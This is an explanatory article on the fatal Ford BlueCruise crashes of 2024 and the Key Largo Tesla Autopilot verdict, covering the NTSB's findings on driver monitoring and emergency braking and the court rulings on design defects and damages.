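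The regulation requires the car to let the driver interrupt both the warning and the braking. The manufacturer may count any deliberate action as an interruption, such as flooring the accelerator or switching on an indicator. This suits a driver who has seen a gap and means to steer into it, but a driver who panics and hits the accelerator while trying to brake could cancel the braking that would have saved them.

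## The two Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a second one. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The two Ford drivers had minor injuries. Both were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways Ford has approved. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both switched on, but neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

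The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The cars had logged each driver's gaze five times a second just before impact, so the Board could compare where the drivers were looking with how the software classified their gaze.

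### The last half-minute in San Antonio

The Ford driver, aged 44, was on his way home to Houston and following the car's navigation to a charging station. It was 9:48 p.m. and traffic was sparse. The road was straight, dry and lit, and gave him a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A driver ahead of him, travelling at 65 to 70 mph, had avoided the Honda by quickly changing lanes. Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped in the centre lane, though its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit in Texas.

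BlueCruise alerted the Ford driver to look back at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact, each time with a message and a chime. Each alert meant that he had been looking away for at least five continuous seconds. Before the second alert, he must therefore have looked away at least 13 seconds before impact, and he was still looking away when the Honda came into view.

The later alert had nothing to do with the Honda, but it came early enough to save the Honda's driver. At 74.7 mph, the invented driver of the earlier examples, who responds in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, would have to start responding 3.9 seconds before reaching the Honda. The alert left about twice that. The Ford driver probably did look up, since the alerts did not escalate, but then he went back to the screen. According to NTSB, his last five seconds went as follows:

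| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for a total of 1.0 second. The first glance began 3.6 seconds before impact, slightly too late to stop but early enough to slow down. If he had recognised the danger at once and responded like the hypothetical driver, he would have hit the Honda at about 26 mph. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

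It is not surprising that the driver missed the stationary car. The NTSB cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which people watched very short driving clips, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed nearly half a second. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of the clips, viewers missed 57% of the hazards. A stationary car in the middle lane of a quiet motorway is even rarer. The driver also had to notice that the car was stationary, mainly from how fast it seemed to grow, and a 0.4-second glance gives little time for that.

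### A timer that a glance resets

BlueCruise's driver monitoring system uses a camera on top of the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. The software divides the view from the driver's seat into zones and counts only the windscreen as the road. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a message on the instrument panel and a chime. A driver who is looking at the panel gets only the message at first, and the chime three seconds later. If the driver still does not look at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to 6 mph or to a stop. The hands-free mode relies on the camera alone, but BlueCruise also has a mode that requires hands on the wheel, in which a message appears after 15 seconds without any steering force.

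This sequence should work on someone who stares at a phone in their lap. It does little about repeated short looks away, because a glance at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second timer. A driver who looked away for 4.8 seconds, glanced up for 0.2 seconds and repeated this for an hour would have their eyes off the road 96% of the time and never get an alert. In San Antonio, the software classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence.

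A lenient timer is partly justified because all drivers look at their mirrors and instruments, and a chime for every glance would soon become a nuisance alarm. Each of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the longest look that NHTSA recommends for using a device built into a car. But a driver can take several short looks, each harmless on its own, and still not be watching the road. A timer that measures each look separately will not detect this.

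The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, counts them together. The NTSB compared Ford's design with Euro NCAP's criteria for a top rating.

| | BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
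| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Car must detect it |

The Board cites a version of the criteria from October 2025, so Ford could not have designed the 2022 car to meet it. The stricter timers also might not have saved the man in the Honda. The three-second limit would have triggered the last alert earlier, at least 10 seconds before impact, but the Ford driver already had enough time to respond to the alert he got. The limit on repeated looks away from the road is more likely to have helped, because his short glances back would not have restarted the count. However, if he had looked at the road for two seconds between the two alerts, the count would have restarted from zero and, based on the recorded glances alone, might have reached only nine seconds by impact.

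The Board calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. The error makes little difference, but this estimate is slightly too high, because the look that set off the alert at 29 seconds must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact, before the 30-second period started.

Euro NCAP's criteria affect a car's rating, but a carmaker can legally sell a car that does not meet them. European law has also moved towards monitoring the driver's eyes. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply it and requires the car to check both the driver's hands and eyes. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no standard of its own for driver monitoring.

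### Philadelphia and the phone in the line of sight

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in roadworks where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The 23-year-old Ford driver approached in the same lane at 71 to 72 mph. NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis.

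She got an alert to look at the road 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the software recorded her looking through the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a single picture from the car's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand around a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the steering wheel. The Board thinks it was probably her phone.

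Investigators tested this in November 2024 with another 2022 Mach-E. They seated a driver in the same position, had him hold a phone on top of the wheel, and asked him to look at various points while they watched the software's output. When he looked at the phone, the software classified him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column, facing the driver, and cannot see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It can measure the direction of the eyes but not what they are focused on. When the driver looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, the software classified him as looking at the instruments, so he would eventually have got an alert.

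The car also could not have detected that she was drunk. Ford's drowsiness detection relies on irregular steering by the driver, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

On that bend, a driver with a clear view could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. NTSB calculates that this gave about 5 seconds at 71 mph, and would have given 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. The hypothetical driver needs 3.8 seconds to respond and stop from 71 mph and 2.9 seconds from 45 mph, so speeding would have cut that driver's margin from 5 seconds to little more than 1. The Ford's driver may have had less time, because a Hyundai Genesis travelling ahead of her blocked her view. Its driver swerved round the stationary cars just before the crash, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's recorder kept only the last two seconds of data about the road ahead, so nobody can tell how long the Genesis had blocked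 the view.

The Board concluded that the Ford driver had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and start to avoid it. That is convincing for a sober driver at 45 mph but less certain at 71 mph, because the driver may have lost the one spare second due to the Genesis. However, the Genesis's sudden swerve also warned anyone watching.

### Why neither car braked

In San Antonio, the module that records what the sensors detect saved nothing about the crash. No other module records collision warnings, so there is no way to check whether the car gave one, though the driver did not remember any alert. In Philadelphia, the module's data showed that the car was tracking a moving vehicle two seconds before impact, probably the Genesis as it left the lane. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the data showed no vehicle ahead. The Elantra first appeared at 0.4 seconds, when it was 49 feet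 away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. Emergency braking requires a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, which was too late for any driver to react, and the warning may never have sounded.

BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control would not have slowed for either stationary car. It normally keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but at speeds above 65 mph it does not respond to a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid false braking, because at long range the radar can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. Even a driver who had read the manual carefully could see the car slow for a stationary queue at 60 mph and expect it to do the same at 70.

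The remaining safeguard was automatic emergency braking. According to the manual, it can detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach, although it may work less well at night. But Ford's representatives told NTSB that they would not expect any current system that combines radar and a camera to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these, at night and at high speed. The Mach-E had done well in safety organisations' tests, but those used lower speeds. The American government tested automatic braking for a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at up to 50 mph.

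Ford nevertheless let drivers use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph, and at up to 113 mph with their hands on the wheel. Drivers can also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, though neither driver in these crashes had done so. So at night on a fast road, the driver's attention was the only dependable protection against hitting a stationary car.

Even late braking would have helped a great deal. The new American rule requires cars to avoid all contact at speeds up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car braking at 1 g from that speed has to start 146 feet from the obstacle. A car travelling at 74 mph that started braking at the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. Citing a study of American crash data, the NTSB puts the risk of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The Philadelphia car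 first detected the Elantra at a third of the 146-foot distance.

The Ford also had a version of cruise control that uses road signs and a digital map to adjust to the speed limit. BlueCruise works without this feature, and the Board inferred from the car's speed that the feature was off in Philadelphia. Even with it on, the driver could have set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, which would have been 65 mph in the roadworks.

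### Looking without expecting to act

The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance, meaning that they used the automation without monitoring it properly or in conditions it was not designed for. The San Antonio driver had owned the car from new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and apparently understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, so more instruction would probably not have made much difference. The usual explanation from vigilance experiments, that attention fades after about half an hour, does not fit very well, because the San Antonio crash came in the 26th minute after the driver started the car and the Philadelphia crash in the 16th. According to the Board, drivers learn from experience which situations the car handles well, such as a straight road with little traffic, and relax in those, which is reasonable on almost every trip.

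Studies of ordinary drivers support this. Several that the Board cites found that people using Level 2 systems handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, than when they drive manually. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found considerably more of this behavior with a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same maker. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony, because the improved system made drivers worse at supervising it. In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the make.

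Looking away from the road for too long is dangerous even if the driver looks back before a hazard appears. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), a hazard appeared just after drivers had looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Those who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After looks of more than 1.6 seconds, the average response took 2 seconds and collisions were more frequent. These people were driving manually, so they at least expected to brake themselves.

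In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested drivers who did not have that expectation. The drivers supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them explicitly about the system's limits. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. Some may have thought a bag was not worth braking for, but others expected the car to deal with it. The NTSB cites the study as evidence that drivers can detect a hazard and still leave it to the automation.

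A perfect eye-tracking camera would have classified those 21 drivers as attentive. Better monitoring could have helped the San Antonio driver, who was not looking, but it cannot ensure that a driver who is looking will act. One alternative is to give the driver more to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more involved when they shared the steering with the car, although lane-keeping was less precise. Shared steering requires hands on the wheel, so it gives up the hands-free driving that makes BlueCruise attractive.

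Some inattention might be acceptable if partial automation prevented many crashes. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, Cicchino (2024) compared Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only features such as automatic braking and lane-departure warning. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, she found no reduction in crashes from adding Level 2. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer hands-free systems. But given this result, makers should have to show that Level 2 prevents crashes, since the warnings and automatic brakes that do prevent them don't require the driver to hand over the steering.

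### How the Board divided the responsibility

The Board found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. The San Antonio driver failed to respond because overreliance on BlueCruise led to distraction, probably by the navigation screen. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. The Philadelphia driver failed to respond because of the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate the speed-limit function properly with BlueCruise, which allowed her to drive that fast in roadworks.

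NTSB therefore names Ford as a contributor only in the Philadelphia crash, and only over speed. It also found that the five-second timer "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction", which applies more directly to the San Antonio crash. Neither statement mentions the regulator, NHTSA, but separate findings criticise it for having no standards for driver monitoring and no requirement to record what Level 2 systems do in a crash. NTSB also found that NHTSA had missed a November 2024 deadline, set by Congress, for a rule requiring technology in new cars to prevent drunk driving.

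These findings do not settle who is to blame, legally or otherwise. The Board's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Still, its division of causes seems a little hard on the San Antonio driver and easy on Ford. He neglected a task that was his and that he had enough time to do. But Ford's software classified his behavior as attentive, and many other drivers behave similarly.

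The Board made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to count repeated short looks away, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set tighter limits on speeding. It asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car, along with data recording and automatic crash reports to the manufacturer. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle. The recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles and would not change cars already on the road.

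### Ford and the regulator since the crashes

According to Skores, in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The company promised to seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's statement about defects is compatible with the Board's findings, because the Board objected to the design, and ISO and SAE International do not count a design's inherent limits as a system failure. On 14 April 2026, NTSB wrote to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation, asking each to say within 90 days what it had done or intended to do.

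NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 25 April 2024, less than two months after the Philadelphia crash. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes* reports that the agency later upgraded this to an engineering analysis of 129,222 vehicles from model years 2021 to 2024. The agency wanted to examine the system's limits and "drivers' ability to respond to scenarios that exceed system limitations", as quoted in Teslarati's *NHTSA dives deeper into Ford BlueCruise investigation*. In June 2025, NHTSA sent Ford a formal request for information and said it knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones.

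Ford told the regulator that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse, Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. But Ford had reason to expect inattention. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 showing that some test drivers stopped paying attention to the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Jacobs reports that in one trial using General Motors' competing system, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system switched off. Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts, and has seen no sign of confusion among customers since the launch.

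The company also argues that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and points to more than half a billion miles of use. But the main problem is that drivers may not pay attention. Half a billion miles is also a small sample for judging deaths. At the average American rate, that distance would result in between six and seven deaths, and fewer on motorways, which are safer than other roads. Ford has reported three fatal crashes to NHTSA, including those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, which together killed three people.

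Ford may not know about every crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when its staff found a post by the driver on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators called. The data that Ford's cars routinely send to the company do not include whether the airbags have gone off. Between July 2021 and the end of 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes with Level 2 systems in use, while Tesla, which learns of most such crashes automatically from its cars, reported 2,439. The NTSB thinks the gap is too large to be explained only by the many differences between the two companies' systems, and that crashes involving makers other than Tesla are probably going unreported.

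## The Key Largo crash and the verdict against Tesla

The NTSB leaves fault to the courts. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami, hearing a civil suit over a crash at Key Largo, Florida, had to divide fault between the driver and Tesla, which made his Level 2 car. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. A few miles from home, he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, crossed a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe, having stopped to look at the stars (Michigan Public, 2025). The crash killed Benavides Leon and left Angulo with broken bones and a brain injury.

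### A minute without a sound

About five weeks before the verdict, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on which claims and experts the jury would hear. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also sets out the facts both sides agreed on. The times and distances in the table below come from that order, with distances converted to seconds at 62 mph. The middle rows are approximate because the junction and the Tahoe are treated as the same place.

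| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 66 | A message on the dashboard says that the cruise control will not brake |
| 11 | An attentive driver has a clear view of the junction, from at least 1,000 feet |
| 5.8 | The car comes within 525 feet, the stated range of its forward collision warning |
| 3.5 | The hypothetical driver of the earlier examples must start to respond |
| 1.65 | Autopilot switches itself off and shows a visual alert |

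While McGee was reaching for the phone, the car detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible alert. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking can both work at up to 90 mph in this model, but neither came on.

A driver looking at the floor cannot see a message on the dashboard, and the alert at 1.65 seconds was too late anyway. The hypothetical driver, responding to it in 1.5 seconds, would still have hit the Tahoe at about 60 mph. If an alert had sounded at 525 feet, a driver who took four seconds to look up and brake would have hit it at about 20 mph, and one who took 1.5 seconds would have stopped in time. The results for the earlier alert are a best case, because a car seldom recognises a hazard at the limit of its range.

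McGee accepted that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up, and that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash. He had about three times as long as an attentive driver needed. The lawsuit was therefore about why he wasn't looking and whether Tesla contributed to that.

### What the accelerator switched off

Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on two-lane roads like Card Sound Road, so McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster. Drivers do this with ordinary cruise control too, and the car returns to the set speed when they lift their foot. In the Tesla, Autosteer kept steering while the driver overrode the cruise control, but the cruise control would not brake. The car displayed a message about the lack of braking after six seconds.

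McGee's foot had therefore disabled part of the automation but left lane-centring on, which made it easier to look away. In a car without lane-centring, a driver who reaches around on the floor for several seconds will probably start to drift, and may notice. Bloom made a similar point when explaining why the jury could find that Autopilot had made McGee less attentive.

The two sides disagreed about whether the pedal had also disabled automatic emergency braking, which is a separate system. They agreed that Autopilot stays engaged with the pedal pressed by 20%, and that McGee never pressed it further than that. Tesla also argued that, regardless of the pedal, the emergency systems were designed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, largely accepted this, and listed the Tahoe's angle, the lighting and the Tesla's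 speed among the likely reasons. Their other expert, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. The pedal did stop the cruise control from braking, but nobody established that it also stopped the emergency brakes.

An override like this is hard to interpret. UN Regulation 152 lets a manufacturer treat flooring the accelerator as a deliberate decision to cancel emergency braking. But a driver who presses the pedal lightly to go 62 mph instead of 45 is choosing a speed, and probably isn't thinking about emergencies. Tesla's publicity also gave drivers some reason to expect help. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar would make the car brake for anything large or dense, and that this would probably work better with Autopilot on.

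### Twenty-three strikeouts

In 2019, Tesla's Autopilot measured a driver's attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, a cruder method than the camera in the Ford crashes. After three warnings the driver got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, or about one on each 100-mile commute. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again, which took him 2.5 minutes on average. On the day of the crash he had received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout.

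McGee received these warnings and had learned that ignoring them had little consequence. Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, either because Autopilot would have been unavailable that day or because McGee would have behaved better to keep it. Tesla objected that a different penalty would have changed the sequence of strikeouts, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended on 25 April. The District Court found this objection persuasive but left the jury to weigh it. Tesla has since introduced a suspension of that kind.

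In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to improve how Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention. NHTSA had concluded that these checks were weak, and that Autopilot encouraged people to trust it because it was easy to switch on and did a great deal by itself. Cummings thought the recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash by suspending McGee's access to Autopilot. But Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

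NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes since the recall. Fourteen of them were frontal or involved drivers switching the system off by accident. The recall did not end the problem, and the crash count alone cannot show whether crashes became rarer without the distance driven before and after.

### The claims that reached the jury

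Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo brought four claims in *Benavides v. Tesla*, and Bloom dismissed two before the trial. The manufacturing defect claim failed because there was no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's design. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured people to have relied on the false statement themselves, and the couple beside the road had not. The claims of defective design and failure to warn remained.

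Florida courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Bloom held that the plaintiffs could rely on the consumer-expectation test alone, so they did not have to find another car from 2019 that would have stopped.

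The plaintiffs alleged three defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, did too little to keep them attentive, and sold a car that detected obstacles without braking or warning. The evidence about roads was probably the strongest. The manual restricted Autosteer to motorways and other limited-access roads, and the car could identify the class of road from its GPS position. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors already did so with Super Cruise.

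Causation was harder to establish. The defect had to be a substantial factor in the injuries, but it did not have to be the only or main one. Moore conceded that McGee could have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Cummings agreed that it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Bloom still let the claim go forward, because plaintiffs only have to show that causation is more likely than not, and McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid collisions.

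### A manual, a message and a name

Tesla answered the failure-to-warn claim partly by arguing that no warning was necessary, because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking and Florida law does not require a maker to warn of an obvious danger. Bloom thought the jury had to consider instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and she found that reasonable people could disagree.

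The owner's manual had several pages of warnings. One said that above 50 mph the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the car in front moved out of the way. Another said that automatic emergency braking was designed to make an impact less severe, not to avoid it. McGee had read none of this. In Florida, that usually defeats a claim, because better wording would not have helped someone who never looked at it. An exception applies if the maker is to blame for the warning going unread, and Cummings argued that the electronic manual on the car's touchscreen was hard to access. The jury could therefore consider where Tesla had put its warnings as well as their wording.

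The messages on the screen reached more drivers. Before using Autosteer for the first time, drivers had to enable it on the touchscreen, where Tesla told them to do so only if they would pay close attention to the road. Each time they engaged it, Tesla displayed another message telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The District Court classed these messages as instructions rather than warnings because they did not mention the risk of injury or death, and held that they could not satisfy the duty to warn as a matter of law. That distinction makes sense for a product like a tin of solvent, but adding the word "death" probably would not have changed the behaviour of a driver who had been through 23 strikeouts.

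The product's name may have undermined all these texts. NHTSA found "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control, and noted that other makers tend to use words such as "assist". But there was little evidence of how many people the name misleads. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself, and Cummings had no data of her own showing that the word confused people. McGee himself knew that the car wasn't self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs or traffic lights, and that driving safely was his job.

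Yet McGee also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would stop for a parked car. Bloom compared him to a captain who answers for the voyage but trusts the first mate to step in. Written warnings work well for telling drivers that they are responsible for driving, which McGee already understood, but much less well for correcting expectations formed over months of uneventful trips. He testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual. The plaintiffs used this testimony to argue that the manual was inadequate, though it could equally mean that no manual would have made a difference.

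### The verdict

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Angulo's injuries at $70 million. Tesla's 33% share of the $129 million was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

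Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the result as a sign that the jury accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. The plaintiffs' lawyer had conceded that McGee was negligent, so the jury could blame Tesla without excusing McGee.

The punitive award had to meet a much higher standard, because Florida requires clear and convincing evidence and, in cases about cars, proof that the maker showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025, a state appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, reasoning that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because she had more evidence. The NTSB had warned Tesla, other makers had restricted their systems, and Tesla had the means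 to do the same.

After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the plaintiffs had turned the jury against the company with evidence about Musk's predictions, other accidents and its handling of the crash data, although Bloom had already rejected the accusation that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. It also pointed out that the jury had given Angulo $16 million more than he asked for. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

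### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. It mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding in the dark with his eyes off the road and his foot on the accelerator. Tesla says that tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 showed that none could have avoided a collision at his speed. This is a serious point because Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the maker built it.

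Business groups support Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake more often when there is no danger. It also warns that carmakers will leave out useful safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for lacking others. The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers sees liability instead as a reason for companies to make safer products.

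Tesla's point about the cars of 2019 is a good answer to the complaint that the Model S failed to brake. It does not answer the complaints about roads and attention, because a restriction on where Autopilot worked would have switched it off well before the last few seconds. Tesla says General Motors needed such a restriction because its system was hands-free. But Tesla may not have to defeat every theory, because it argues that it is entitled to a new trial if even one theory put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence. The braking theory looks the most vulnerable.

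The punitive damages are also at risk. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla says that Florida's cap applies to its own share of the compensation, and that the federal constitution limits the award further, to no more than that share. If the court left everything else alone, the possible results would be these:

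| Punitive damages | Amount | Total against Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| As awarded | $200 million | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of compensation | $128 million | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| None | $0 | $43 million |

If the cap were calculated from the whole $129 million instead, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. The court had not ruled by 9 November 2026, when Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was again urging it to throw out the verdict.

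### A heavier foot in Texas

Tesla's argument about the accelerator would be stronger in the case of a fatal 2026 crash in Texas, where investigators found that the driver had overridden the system with the pedal. Nkozi Knight compares that crash with the one in Key Largo in a comment on Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). According to the reported vehicle data, the Texas driver pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph on a residential street. Knight argues that a driver who commands full acceleration cannot then shift the main blame back to the car, but that Tesla should still have to say whether the car detected that the drivable road was ending.

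That seems right about causation. At Key Largo, McGee pressed the accelerator no more than a fifth of the way and left the car to steer, which fits a driver who was relying on the automation. Full acceleration, by contrast, overwhelms whatever the automation was doing. But it does not by itself establish blame, since people sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. A maker could reasonably design the car to check whether the driver intends full acceleration towards the end of a road, even if the driver keeps final control.

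### How people divide the blame

Psychologists have studied whether people blame the driver or the car more for such crashes. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some cases, the secondary driver wrongly overrode a primary driver who was driving correctly. In others, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, so both were at fault.

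When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a person in its place. The researchers concluded that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that governments should not leave its safety standards to the courts.

People are not always lenient towards machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) describes two later studies that compared automated cars with human drivers who made the same mistakes. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account, but blamed the automated cars more. The difference may be that these cars had no human driver to share the blame.

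The Key Largo crash resembles the shared-control cases, in which both driver and car failed, and the jury did put twice as much fault on McGee as on Tesla. One verdict cannot confirm the experiments, because McGee's conduct was bad enough to explain the split without any bias. Unlike the participants, the jurors could also punish the company separately from dividing the fault. McGee's two-thirds of the fault corresponds to $86 million of the compensation, while Tesla, with one third, faces a $243 million judgment.

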